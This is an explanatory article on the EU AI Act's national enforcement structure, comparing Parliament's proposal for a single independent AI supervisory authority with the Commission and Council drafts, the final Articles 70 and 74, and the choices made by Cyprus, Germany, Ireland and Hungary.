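# The European Parliament's proposal for one independent AI supervisory authority in each member state

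## What Parliament proposed in June 2023, and the drafts it answered

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the elected European Parliament then each adopted a position, and the three institutions negotiated a common text in meetings called trilogues. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets transparency rules for some others, such as systems that talk to people. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which are either put to a use the Act lists as risky, such as hiring or credit scoring, or part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Most of these duties fall on the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and some fall on the deployer, who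 uses it.

Enforcement rests mainly with the member states, because the Act uses the enforcement system of product safety law. National authorities already check goods on sale under a 2019 EU market surveillance regulation, and the AI Act extends that regulation to AI systems, including stand-alone software. *Proposal for AI Act* (Gross, 2021), a Commission presentation to the governments' experts, placed implementation at the national level and coordination at the European level.

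The national work is split between a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, the provider usually assesses whether it meets the Act's requirements, but sometimes an outside organisation, called a notified body, does this instead. The notifying authority approves and monitors these bodies. The market surveillance authority deals with systems that are already on the market. In the procedure that Gross described, it evaluates a system that presents a risk and, if it finds a breach, orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its national market, and it informs the Commission and the other states. If none of them objects within three months, the other states must take matching measures, so action by one country's authority can lead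 to a product being shut out of the whole EU market. If any of them objects, the Commission decides.

The second job, market surveillance, is probably the more important one. In *Key enforcement issues of the AI Act should lead EU trilogue debate*, an analysis for the Brookings Institution, Engler (2023) expected reviews by notified bodies to be rare, because providers of most high-risk systems could certify themselves faster and with less risk of a bad result. If so, enforcement of the law would depend mostly on market surveillance and on who carries it out.

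### The Commission's default and the Council's open number

Article 59 of the draft set out how many authorities each state needed. The Commission's version, which the European Parliament (2024) printed beside its own amendments in the EU's Official Journal, required every state to name a national supervisory authority. That body would also act as notifying authority and market surveillance authority, unless the state had "organisational and administrative reasons" to designate more than one authority.

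A state that used the exception to have several authorities had to tell the Commission its reasons, but nothing in Article 59 let the Commission reject them. The state would still have had one national supervisory authority, which would coordinate the others and serve as the Commission's single contact point. It would also represent the state on a proposed European Artificial Intelligence Board, an advisory body that the Commission would chair. The Commission explained in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, that it wanted organisational efficiency and an official point of contact for the public and for other authorities.

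The governments loosened the arrangement. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), which the French government drafted that May while chairing the Council's meetings, already allowed "one or several designated authorities", depending on each state's organisational needs. It also extended the time for setting them up to twelve months, because several states had raised concerns about governance. The French note did not name the states or specify their concerns.

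The Council's agreed position kept the sentence about one or several authorities. Ministers adopted it on 6 December 2022, as the Council of the EU (2022) announced that day. The text before them, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), required each state to designate at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. It removed the national supervisory authority from Article 59, along with the duty to explain a choice of several bodies. States could appoint "any kind of public entity". Their ambassadors had agreed unanimously to send this text to the ministers, so no government insisted on the Commission's default at that stage. Article 70 of the final Act also lets one or more authorities do the work.

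### What Amendments 553 to 565 required

Parliament took the opposite position in its vote on 14 June 2023. Amendments 553 to 565 rewrote Article 59, whose new title referred to the designation of "national supervisory authorities". They removed the exception and required each state to designate one authority within three months of the Act's entry into force. The authority would be responsible for applying the Act in its country, act as market surveillance authority and serve as the single point of contact, reachable by electronic means.

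Parliament also expanded the Commission's requirements for the authority's staff and resources. The Commission had asked for enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. Parliament added personal data protection, cybersecurity and competition law to these subjects, and required states to provide technical resources and infrastructure as well as money and people. States would review these needs every year and report to the Commission on whether the resources were adequate. The Council had shortened the same paragraph to ask for adequate money, technical equipment and "well qualified human resources", without listing any subjects.

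The gap was even wider on independence. Under Amendment 558, the members of the authority could "neither seek nor take instructions from any body". The Council of the EU also wanted market surveillance authorities to act independently, impartially and without bias, but it put this in a recital and did not ban instructions. A department inside a ministry could plausibly have met the Council's standard, but it probably could not have met Parliament's, since civil servants in a ministry ordinarily answer to a minister. This difference may have mattered as much as the number of authorities to a government deciding whom to appoint.

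The remaining changes to the article were smaller. The authority would have to meet minimum cybersecurity standards and keep information confidential. When drafting guidance on AI in an area covered by other EU law, it would have to consult the authority for that area. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, would supervise their use of AI, as in the other two drafts.

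Amendment 565 added Article 59a for cases that involve two or more states. Each authority would act on its own territory, and the authority of the state where the infringement took place would lead. The authorities would have to share information and try to reach a consensus. The article contained no rule for an infringement that took place in several states at once.

### A vote in Parliament's AI Office

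The single authority would also have a role at EU level. Parliament's text replaced the advisory board in the Commission's draft with an AI Office, an independent EU body with its own legal personality, staff and seat in Brussels. (In the final Act, "AI Office" refers to a part of the Commission.) Under Amendment 532, the representative of each state's national supervisory authority would have one vote on the office's management board. The Commission, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's cybersecurity agency and its Fundamental Rights Agency would sit on the board without a vote. The board would make strategic decisions, adopt the budget, appoint the executive director and elect its chair from among the voting members.

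This changed who would lead coordination. In its own draft, the Commission would have chaired the board, convened its meetings and prepared the agenda. In the European Parliament's version, the national enforcers would have run the office, and Amendment 558 would have let them do so without instructions from their governments. The Council had also removed the Commission as chair, but it gave the seats to representatives of the member states, who could come from any public body with suitable powers.

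The office would have had little power over companies. It could mediate serious disagreements between authorities and coordinate joint investigations into large cases, such as those where a system was likely to affect at least 45 million people in more than one state, but the national authorities would have kept the powers to investigate. In a recital, Parliament raised the possibility of a full AI agency if the office could not secure consistent application and effective cross-border enforcement.

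Other amendments gave the national authority more work. Providers, and deployers who had identified an incident, would have to report serious incidents to it within 72 hours, whereas the Commission had allowed providers 15 days. Individuals could complain to it and go to court if it did not handle the complaint. It could carry out unannounced inspections, acquire samples to reverse-engineer a system and, once other means had failed, demand access to trained models. Many deployers would have to notify it when they assessed a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights. A small or underfunded body would have struggled to do all this, which helps to explain the detailed demands about staff.

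The Commission's draft had already made a single authority the default, and Parliament made it compulsory. Some of Parliament's additions resemble the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law of 2016, which also forbids supervisory authorities to take instructions and has a lead authority for cross-border cases. But that law allows a state to have more than one authority, so Parliament's proposal was stricter on this point than its apparent model. Parliament also added to the preamble a reference to the joint opinion that the EU's data protection bodies had issued on the draft in June 2021, but it did not credit that opinion with the idea of a single authority in its recitals on national supervision.

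### Supervisors outside the single authority

All three drafts left some work with existing regulators, and Parliament also kept a separate role for the notifying authority, so "one" authority did not mean that a single body would do everything.

| Task | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving notified bodies | National supervisory authority, unless the state names another | At least one notifying authority | A notifying authority |
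| AI in regulated products | Product regulator | Product regulator, or another authority in justified circumstances | Product regulator leads, but follows the national supervisory authority on points that only the AI Act covers |
| AI at financial institutions | Financial supervisor | Financial supervisor, or another authority in justified circumstances | Financial supervisor |
| AI in law enforcement | Data protection authority, or the body that supervises the police | The same choice | Data protection authority |
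| Other high-risk uses, such as hiring and education | National supervisory authority, unless the state names another | Whichever authority or authorities the state chooses | National supervisory authority |

The product rule was the most unusual. If a medical device contained a high-risk AI system, the medical device regulator would have led the procedure in all three versions. In the European Parliament's version, though, the national supervisory authority could have issued measures on any aspect that only the AI Act covered, and the device regulator would have had to follow them. Parliament expected the two to work together, and a recital suggested that product regulators send competent staff to help the AI authority. One authority in each country would have interpreted the AI rules, but a manufacturer would have had to deal with two regulators in a single case, and there could have been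 disputes over which aspects only the AI Act covered.

Parliament's text was less clear about notifying authorities. The Commission's draft had made the national supervisory authority the notifying authority by default. Parliament removed that role from Article 59 but kept Article 30, which still required each state to designate or establish a notifying authority. Neither article settled whether one body could hold both roles, so a state might well have ended up with two AI authorities even under Parliament's draft, the strictest of the three.

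Parliament left the paragraph of Article 63 on financial supervisors unchanged, so the authority that already supervised a bank would also have supervised its credit-scoring system. For AI used in law enforcement, the Commission and the Council would both have let a state choose between its data protection authority and the body that already supervised the police. Parliament required states to use the data protection authority. Its amended paragraph no longer mentioned migration and asylum, which seems to have left AI in those fields to the national supervisory authority when it was not used for law enforcement.

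The dispute was therefore narrower than the call for one authority suggests. It concerned the high-risk uses that had no supervisor under the Act's special rules, especially employment and education, and who would make the final decisions on AI in products.

### The arguments for one authority and for many

Writing just after the vote, Engler gave two main reasons for Parliament's design. The first is that a single authority is more likely to attract skilled people and build up expertise than a wide range of agencies that each need a few AI specialists. There were signs that such people were scarce. Germany was struggling to hire technical staff for new data laboratories in its federal ministries, and its leading graduate programme in data science for public policy admitted 20 students a year. Of the EU's five most populous countries, only Spain, which had a new AI agency, seemed to Engler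 well prepared. He acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence on the EU's readiness, and these examples come from only a few countries. But they suggest a shortage of specialists, which would make it harder to staff many agencies than one.

The second reason is coordination. With one authority per state, an official who needs a counterpart abroad usually has one office to call, and each of these offices has a vote in the AI Office Parliament proposed. With many sectoral authorities, the EU would need a range of coordination councils. This argument is sound but easy to overstate, because employment regulators in different countries could coordinate with one another about hiring software, as financial supervisors do about banks. Having many authorities would, however, make it harder to apply the Act's general concepts consistently across sectors, for example by holding risk assessments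 for hiring tools and exam-grading tools to similar standards.

The drawback of a separate AI authority is that it will know less about recruitment than a labour regulator does, and AI specialists and subject specialists will work in separate agencies. Engler pointed to the United States, where rules for AI in particular fields had proved complex, including guidance on how disability law applies to hiring software. Dividing responsibility by technology also means that one regulator handles rejections by a manager and another handles rejections by an algorithm, though the job and the harm may be the same. Employers who use software to rank candidates and a person to choose from the list would answer to both regulators.

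The strength of this objection depends on which body a state appoints. Parliament's text did not require a new body, although Engler assumed that the authority would be separate from existing regulators. A state could have designated its data protection authority, for example, if it was independent and had the necessary staff. That would have helped with privacy questions but done little for hiring or education, so it would have only partly answered the objection.

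The Council of the EU had its own plan for the shortage of specialists, which was to pool them at EU level. It proposed shared testing facilities, a central pool of independent experts, and standing groups in which market surveillance authorities and notifying authorities would meet. National agencies could then borrow experts they could not hire. It is doubtful that borrowed experts can replace permanent staff in a long investigation, but the proposal does weaken the claim that several authorities must each build a full AI team.

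The Council justified allowing several authorities by citing each state's "specific national organisational characteristics and needs" and the flexibility to choose representatives. These reasons concern a government's freedom to arrange its own administration, and the Council did not argue that several authorities would enforce the Act better. Parliament gave hardly more justification for a single authority. Its recital on the subject repeated the Commission's two grounds, efficiency and a point of contact. Its warnings about diverging interpretations and a fragmented market appear in the recitals on the AI Office and joint investigations.

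The strongest official argument for sector regulators concerns banks. The Commission wrote a recital under which financial supervisors should enforce the AI Act at financial institutions so that the AI rules and the financial rules fit together, and both the Council and Parliament kept it. The same reasoning would favour a labour regulator for hiring software, but Parliament did not extend it to employers or schools. This may be because EU law already gives every state a financial supervisor with broad powers over the firms concerned, while recruitment and teaching have no equally uniform counterpart.

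## What the negotiations kept and dropped

The first trilogue took place on 14 June 2023, immediately after Parliament's vote. The three institutions set out their priorities and gave their officials a broad mandate to work on the whole text. Spain took over the Council's presidency in July and negotiated on the governments' behalf for the rest of the year. Before the later rounds, it sent the governments' ambassadors notes on the progress made and the positions it wanted to take. These notes are the main public record of how the negotiators settled the number of authorities, but they cover only the Council's side.

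The negotiators left the question of national authorities until the end. On 10 July the Council of the EU (2023) noted that parts of the text would have to wait for decisions on governance, which covered both the national authorities and the EU bodies above them. On 25 September the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) again listed governance among the political issues to be settled later, along with banned uses, general-purpose AI and exceptions for the police. By 24 November the two sides had provisionally agreed on most of the Act, including Article 30 on notifying authorities. The list of agreed articles that the Council circulated that day skipped from Article 55a to Article 60, leaving out the articles on the EU bodies and national authorities.

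The delay arose partly because governance had become tied to general-purpose AI models, which underlie chatbots and many other products. In its note of 17 October, the Council of the EU suggested that the Commission host a new office to supervise these models, to save the cost of a separate body. National market surveillance, which the Council called "well-functioning", would continue for AI systems. The negotiators discussed this plan on 24 October but did not agree on it. The proposed office later took the name "AI Office" from Parliament's proposal, but not the board of national supervisory authorities that would have run Parliament's version.

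On 28 November, the Council of the EU told the ambassadors that the presidency intended to keep the Council's wording on the number of authorities. It asked them only whether they would accept one market surveillance authority as a single point of contact. The ambassadors approved the revised mandate on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate*. The fifth trilogue, from 6 to 8 December, settled every open political issue. The Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) reported that the text "maintains the Council's position" on the number of authorities and adds the contact point.

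The public record does not show when Parliament gave up the single authority or what it got in return. Negotiators probably settled the question formally in the December round, since it was still open a week earlier. The result matches the presidency's plan of 28 November on both points, so the Council seems to have conceded only the contact point here. Parliament may have regarded the new office for general-purpose models as compensation, but the notes do not describe such an exchange. They do describe one on policing, where the Council had to accept a stricter rule on who supervises police AI systems in order to keep its exceptions for police forces.

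### What Article 70 requires

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 70 requires each state to have at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority, together called national competent authorities. One body may do both jobs, or several may share them, according to the state's "organisational needs". A state may therefore still choose something close to Parliament's model. If it chooses several authorities, it does not have to give the Commission a reason, which the 2021 draft would have required.

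A body that acts as both notifying authority and market surveillance authority must also satisfy Article 28, which sets the rules for notifying authorities. It must avoid conflicts of interest with the organisations it approves, and the people who assess an organisation cannot also decide whether to approve it. A state may leave the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body, which already checks the competence of testing organisations in other fields. The European Commission's *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a June 2025 letter to the governments, asked each of them how it met these conditions. The conditions do not prevent a notifying authority from also carrying out market surveillance.

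| Point | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Number of authorities | One national supervisory authority | At least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority; one or more bodies may do the work |
| Independence | "Independently, impartially and without bias" | The same words |
| Instructions | Members may neither seek nor take them | No ban |
| Power to bind product regulators | Yes, on points that only the AI Act covers | None |
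| Deadline | Three months after entry into force | 2 August 2025, a year after entry into force |
| Required expertise | AI, data, personal data protection, cybersecurity, competition law, fundamental rights, health and safety, standards and legal requirements | The same list without competition law |
| Reporting on resources | Every year | By 2 August 2025, then every two years |
| Contact point | The national supervisory authority | One market surveillance authority |
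| Lead authority in cross-border cases | The authority of the state where the infringement took place | None; authorities and the Commission may propose joint investigations |

Parliament did not get its single authority, but most of what it wanted on resources survived. In place of the Council's shorter paragraph, the final article keeps nearly all of Parliament's list of subjects that staff must know, its demand for technical resources and infrastructure, and the yearly review of what the authorities need. These duties apply to however many authorities a state appoints, so a state with ten must find permanent staff with this knowledge for all ten. That will be hard if specialists are as scarce as Engler suggested.

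Parliament also had partial success with complaints. By October the negotiators had agreed that people could complain to a market surveillance authority, but they had left out the explicit right to go to court that Parliament wanted. The Council of the EU explained that the governments thought national law already provided one.

Only the single point of contact remains of the single authority Parliament proposed. *Recital 153*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, justifies the contact point on the same grounds the Commission gave in 2021 for a body with a much larger role. Article 70 gives the contact point no power over the other authorities in its country.

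Some coordination falls instead to the state's representative on the AI Board, where the governments coordinate and advise the Commission. The draft agreement of 21 January 2024, published by the law firm Schoenherr (2024), requires this person to have the power to "facilitate consistency and coordination" among the national authorities. The representative is also the Board's contact in that country, but does not have to come from the authority that serves as the single point of contact. A state could thus have one office that answers outside enquiries and another that helps coordinate its regulators.

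### Independence without a ban on instructions

The negotiations moved the duty to act independently from the Council's recital, which cannot create a duty on its own, into Article 70, which was a gain for Parliament. The article also requires members of the authorities to refrain from any action incompatible with their duties, as Parliament had asked, but it omits Parliament's ban on their taking instructions.

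The omission was probably deliberate, because the draft that Schoenherr published applies the same ban to the scientific panel, a group of outside experts who advise the AI Office and can help national authorities with investigations. The negotiators therefore already had the wording but did not extend it to the authorities that can order a product off the market.

Without the ban, a government can give the work to a ministry department, or to an agency that takes general directions from a minister. The recital on national authorities supports this reading, since it keeps the Council's phrase "any kind of public entity". Such a department would still have to act independently and impartially, which seems incompatible with obeying a minister's order to drop a case against a particular company. But a minister could probably set its inspection priorities or its budget without breaching Article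 70. The Act does not define independence, so the courts would have to decide which instructions are allowed.

EU law protects the independence of data protection authorities much more firmly. Besides banning instructions, the General Data Protection Regulation requires them to act with "complete independence", free from direct or indirect outside influence. Members serve for at least four years, and a state can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. The authorities choose their own staff and have separate public budgets. In 2010, under an earlier privacy law with the same requirement, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Germany for putting the authorities that supervised private companies under state oversight. The court held that the mere risk of political influence on their decisions was enough to breach the requirement, so an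 ordinary ministry department would not meet it.

The difference has a constitutional basis. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority for data protection, as the Council of the EU pointed out in its October note, but it has no matching article on AI. Parliament would have had to create the stronger protection in the Act, and it managed to do so for only some uses.

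For high-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum, border control, the courts and elections, Article 74 requires the market surveillance authority to be a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions, including the ban on taking instructions. This is the policing concession from the December deal. It gives states more choice of supervisor than Parliament's text did, but also covers more fields.

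Police forces and border agencies are part of the state, so a supervisor who answers to a minister would be checking the government's own conduct. That is a good argument for treating these fields differently, but it also applies to a welfare office that uses AI to decide who receives benefits and a state school that uses it to grade exams. Both uses are on the Act's high-risk list, and a ministry department may supervise either one.

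With private companies, the danger is that a government will favour domestic firms. In early 2024 several governments, including France's and Germany's, argued for softer rules on matters such as the most powerful AI systems to protect their national champions, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. They were lobbying over legislation, but a government with such an interest could also press its regulator to go easy on a domestic firm.

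### Regulators that Article 74 brings in

Article 74 limits a state's freedom under Article 70 by assigning many systems to particular regulators. In their commentary on Article 74, *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*, Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) emphasise that enforcement depends on clarity about which authority is responsible in a given case.

For AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the authority that already oversees the product also supervises the AI by default. If the product's own law has procedures that give equivalent protection, the regulator uses those instead of the AI Act's. The manufacturer therefore deals with one regulator and avoids the divided procedure that Parliament had proposed. But each product regulator interprets the AI rules for itself. A medical device regulator and a toy regulator could ask for different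 evidence that a person can oversee a system, and the Act requires states only to facilitate coordination, without giving any national body the power to settle the difference.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the AI Act two years after its adoption and gave product law a still larger role. It allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements for products whose own legislation protects people equally well.

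Financial supervisors are the default for high-risk systems at banks, insurers and similar firms, but only where the system is directly connected with a financial service. That clearly includes a bank's credit-scoring model but probably not the software it uses to hire cashiers, so a different authority would supervise the hiring software. Banking supervisors must also report to the European Central Bank anything they find that could matter for its supervision of banks.

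States may choose authorities other than the default regulators for products and finance in "appropriate circumstances" if they ensure coordination with those regulators. The European Commission asked states that had done so to justify their choice. A government can have several authorities without giving a reason, but it has to explain why it has moved AI supervision of banks or medical devices to a central one. A single authority for everything would also need the independence of a data protection authority to supervise the police's use of AI.

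These defaults can produce a very large number of authorities. The CMS law firm article *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives an unofficial estimate that averages more than 70 per member state. Many of these authorities would presumably see few AI cases. But CMS argues that AI is now so built into ordinary products and services that no single authority could supervise all of it, and Article 74 largely supports that view.

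Article 77 gives a role to bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, without making them market surveillance authorities. As adopted in 2024, the article lets them request the documentation that the Act requires for a listed high-risk system if they need it for their work. If the documents do not show whether someone's rights were violated, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. An equality body that suspects that a hiring tool discriminates against women could obtain evidence this way, but it would have to use its powers under discrimination law to act on that evidence. This arrangement was never in dispute, since the European Parliament had kept the Commission's version almost unchanged and mainly replaced the market surveillance authority with its proposed national supervisory authority.

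### Later dates for the high-risk rules

States had a year to appoint their authorities, as the Council had wanted, and many took longer. The European Parliament and Council of the EU cited the "delayed establishment" of national governance and late technical standards as reasons for amending the Act in 2026. The delay suggests that Parliament's three-month deadline was unrealistic. It does not prove that dividing the work caused the delay, since a new single authority would also have needed a law, a budget and staff.

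The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The original bans have applied since February 2025, so the national authorities already have some law to enforce, but they cannot yet hold the provider of a hiring system to the high-risk requirements.

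## How four countries chose their authorities: Cyprus, Germany, Ireland and Hungary

In March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming national authorities, only eight of the 27 member states had entries on the Commission's public list of single points of contact, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from Parliament's research service. Three of the eight entries were provisional. In April the Commission's web page with the list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, marked Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as still awaiting final national adoption.

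The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, tracks national decisions directly and found slightly more progress. On 17 June 2026 it counted nine states that had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. Twelve others had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six had appointed nobody. Four of the nine (Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta) had no entry on the Commission's list in April. Denmark's law had been in force since August 2025, so the list seems to lag behind national decisions.

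The June count is out of date too. Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July, so at least ten states now have both authorities. Greece had appointed no authorities in June, but its data protection authority, the Hellenic DPA, now describes itself as the contact point and as the market surveillance authority for banned practices, the high-risk uses listed in the Act and the transparency rules.

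Naming an authority does not always give it powers. Romania's government proposed the communications regulator ANCOM as market surveillance authority and contact point in a memorandum, but in July 2026 it was still drafting the national law needed to set up the framework and the penalties. Until that law is in force, ANCOM cannot carry out checks or fine anyone under the Act.

### Why most states were late

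Only Denmark and Lithuania had legally designated their authorities by the 2 August 2025 deadline, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025), a study of public documents up to 23 July. At that point, 13 states had not announced their choices and 21 had not sent an implementing bill to parliament.

The causes of delay varied. In France the government reportedly spent months dividing the work among competing authorities. Luxembourg's government had sent its bill to parliament months before the deadline, but parliament was still examining it. In Germany an early election in 2025 delayed the work. The French case suggests that a state with many authorities has more to bargain over, but choosing a single authority would not have avoided the delays in Luxembourg or Germany. Denmark and Lithuania chose few authorities and were on time, but two countries are too few to show that the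 first caused the second.

The European Commission can open infringement proceedings against a state that has not designated a market surveillance authority. It does not appear to have done so under the AI Act, but it has acted on similar failures under other laws. The European Commission's *Commission calls on 10 Member States to comply* (2024) announced reasoned opinions, the last formal step before a court case, against ten states, including Germany and Cyprus, that had not named or empowered authorities for the Data Governance Act, a law on data sharing. The Commission was much slower under the EU's deforestation law. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) reports that it sent first letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland over authorities that were due by 30 December 2023. At that pace, the first letters under the AI Act would go out in mid-2028, after the rules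 for hiring and credit scoring have begun to apply.

Information about the authorities' funding and staff is harder to find than their names. In its June 2025 letter to the governments, the European Commission also asked for a report on each authority's financial and human resources, which Article 70 requires. An open letter published by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works warned that authorities without powers and resources cannot carry out their legal responsibilities. The four countries below differ in how many authorities they chose and in how close those authorities are to the government.

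| Country | Legal basis | Market surveillance | Notifying authority | Contact point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | Cabinet decision of 2025; bill published for consultation in 2026 | Commissioner of Communications, with some duties for the data protection commissioner | Commissioner of Communications | Commissioner of Communications |
| Germany | Act in force since 29 July 2026 | Federal Network Agency, with exceptions for finance, regulated products and law enforcement | Federal Network Agency | Federal Network Agency |
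| Ireland | Statutory Instrument 366 of 2025 | 15 existing bodies | Two ministers and two regulators | Enterprise minister, until a national AI office takes over |
| Hungary | Government Decree 344/2025 | Minister for Enterprise Development | National Accreditation Authority | Minister for Enterprise Development |

### Cyprus: one commissioner with three roles

Cyprus comes closest to the single authority that Parliament wanted. Its Commissioner of Communications, who regulates telecommunications and post, is the market surveillance authority, notifying authority and single point of contact. Combining these three roles goes further than Parliament's text and resembles the default in the Commission's 2021 draft.

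The 2025 cabinet decision that appointed the commissioner also gave responsibilities to the Commissioner for Personal Data Protection, according to Politis' *Cyprus Moves to Implement EU AI Rulebook*. The data protection commissioner would be an obvious supervisor for AI used by the police, because Article 74 requires that supervisor to be as independent as a data protection authority.

Cyprus could act early because it used a cabinet decision instead of a law, and Pinto lists it among the first states to notify the Commission. SigmaLive's *EU tightens rules on AI* was published around the time the transparency rules took effect in August 2026. In it, the data protection commissioner, Maria Christofidou, said the government had still not decided on staffing and training, the complaints process or how the authorities would use their powers. It was waiting for a consultancy study of the administrative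 and technical structures it would need.

A bill then went out for public consultation until 16 September 2026. The communications commissioner's office told Politis that there was no institutional vacuum in the meantime, because the 2025 decision had already assigned responsibilities. But the office also said that Cyprus needs the law to define the authorities' powers to inspect and impose penalties. Companies in Cyprus therefore knew early which authority would supervise them, but a year after the deadline they still did not know what powers it would have.

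A second bill would create an AI Directorate inside the commissioner's office. The office's budget law for 2026, the Official Gazette of the Republic of Cyprus' *Ο περί Προϋπολογισμού του Γραφείου Επιτρόπου για τη Ρύθμιση Ηλεκτρονικών Επικοινωνιών* (2026), allows spending of up to €9,294,073 on all its work, including telecommunications and post. Income is only about €6.0 million, nearly all of it fees from those two sectors, and reserves cover the shortfall. Planned spending falls to about €5.4 million in 2027 and is about €5.6 million in 2028. These budgets leave little money for a new directorate just as the high-risk rules begin to apply, so the government will probably have to revise them.

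Hiring could also be difficult. The budget law creates new posts but bars spending on new temporary or fixed-term staff. Most recruits to entry-level posts start on reduced pay for their first two years, and AI specialists can usually earn more elsewhere. The law also requires the minister for transport and communications to approve transfers between budget lines, which gives the minister some influence over the office's priorities, though not over individual cases.

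### Germany: a central agency with exceptions

Germany's cabinet adopted its bill on 10 February 2026. The resulting AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act (KI-MIG in German) gives the central role to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, energy, post and railways. According to the Future of Life Institute, the cabinet's bill made the agency both the market surveillance authority and the notifying authority.

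The exceptions for finance, regulated products and law enforcement follow Article 74, with BaFin as the financial supervisor. The Federal Network Agency supervises the remaining uses, which have no established supervisor, including hiring and education. Parliament and the Council had disagreed over these uses, and Germany's arrangement for them is close to what Parliament proposed, except that the agency cannot bind product regulators.

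Supervision of police AI systems caused the sharpest dispute. In July 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, had recommended that member states use those authorities for market surveillance of high-risk systems and as contact points, citing their independence and their legal and technical skills. Pinto describes how Germany's 2025 draft left them out and relied instead on the Federal Network Agency and a new body inside it. Article 74 allows this for police systems only if the supervisor is as independent as a data protection authority, which is presumably why the draft included the new body.

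Germany's federal and state data protection authorities called the plan a "massive weakening of fundamental rights". According to their statement, the draft justified the choice by the need to remove barriers to innovation and noted that data protection authorities focus mainly on fundamental rights. That focus is a weak reason to exclude them from supervising the police, where violations of rights are the main danger. It is a more persuasive reason for products and hiring software, which also raise questions of accuracy, testing and documentation. The Federal Network Agency has relevant experience in this area because it already checks radio equipment on the market.

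The agency's independence may therefore depend on the type of AI system it is supervising. Whichever body supervises police and border systems must be free from instructions, but a ministry could still give the agency general directions on software used in hiring.

Recruitment matters because the agency's task is large, and it needs the kind of technical staff that German ministries were struggling to hire in 2023. A central authority at least needs only one main team to oversee AI in hiring, education and the other uses that have no sector regulator. It still needs people who understand those sectors, and telecommunications or energy experts cannot supply that knowledge.

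### Ireland: fifteen authorities and a planned AI office

Ireland divided the work among many more bodies. Statutory Instrument 366 of 2025, a regulation that did not need a new act of parliament, designated 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities. Each decides cases in its own field. Ireland also has four notifying authorities: the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, the Minister for Transport, the medicines and medical devices regulator, and the communications regulator.

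Ireland had made its choice official by October 2025, nine months before Germany's law took effect. Having many authorities did not slow Ireland down, probably because it extended the duties of existing bodies. Pinto points out that such bodies can draw on their experience under other EU laws, while new ones need time to organise themselves. But a new body can build its structure around the AI Act from the start.

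The enterprise minister is the single point of contact for now. Article 70 reserves that role for a market surveillance authority, so the minister should also be one of the 15. The government planned to transfer the role to a National AI Office by 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, whose June entry still described the office as a future body. The office would also be the central coordinating authority.

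How much the office can achieve will depend on its powers under Irish law, because the AI Act gives a contact point no authority over other regulators. A right to demand information about open cases would help it notice when two regulators treat similar systems differently. To resolve the difference, it would need their agreement or a power to bind them. A binding power would be legally awkward, because every market surveillance authority must act independently and Ireland's data protection authority cannot take instructions from anyone in its work under privacy law. The office will therefore probably have to rely on persuasion and shared expertise, even if its founding law gives it broad powers.

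Staffing is the other weak point, because 15 separate teams with the expertise that Article 70 requires would be expensive for a country of Ireland's size, and some bodies may handle few cases. A group of specialists in the AI office, available to all 15 bodies, would be a sensible way to reduce the cost. The Council proposed a similar pool at EU level in 2022.

### Hungary: the minister as market surveillance authority

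Hungary first planned something close to a single authority. Pinto notes that a 2024 government resolution envisaged one organisation as notifying authority, market surveillance authority and contact point. Government Decree 344/2025 instead made the Minister for Enterprise Development the market surveillance authority and contact point, and gave the notifying role to the existing National Accreditation Authority. A Hungarian AI Council has an advisory role.

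This arrangement would have breached Parliament's ban on instructions, because a minister belongs to a government that decides collectively under a prime minister. Delegating the cases to the minister's own civil servants would not have solved the problem.

The final Act has no such ban, so appointing a minister as an authority does not by itself breach Article 70. The minister must still act impartially in every case. That is possible in principle if officials handle the investigations without the minister, but the Act does not require this separation.

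The Hungarian minister's other work makes impartiality harder to guarantee. A minister for enterprise development is responsible for helping companies grow, but may have to order one of them to withdraw a product. The conflict would be worst if the company were a domestic firm that the government supports, or if the deployer were another ministry. Ireland's enterprise minister has a similar mix of duties, but other authorities are responsible for most cases there. The Future of Life Institute's June entry for Hungary lists the minister as the only market surveillance authority.

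A minister cannot meet Article 74's stricter conditions on independence for supervising AI systems used in policing, border control and the courts. Hungary's data protection authority would be the simplest choice, and it is already the only body the country has named to protect fundamental rights under Article 77. The government has until December 2027, when the high-risk rules for these uses apply, to give the job to it or another independent body.

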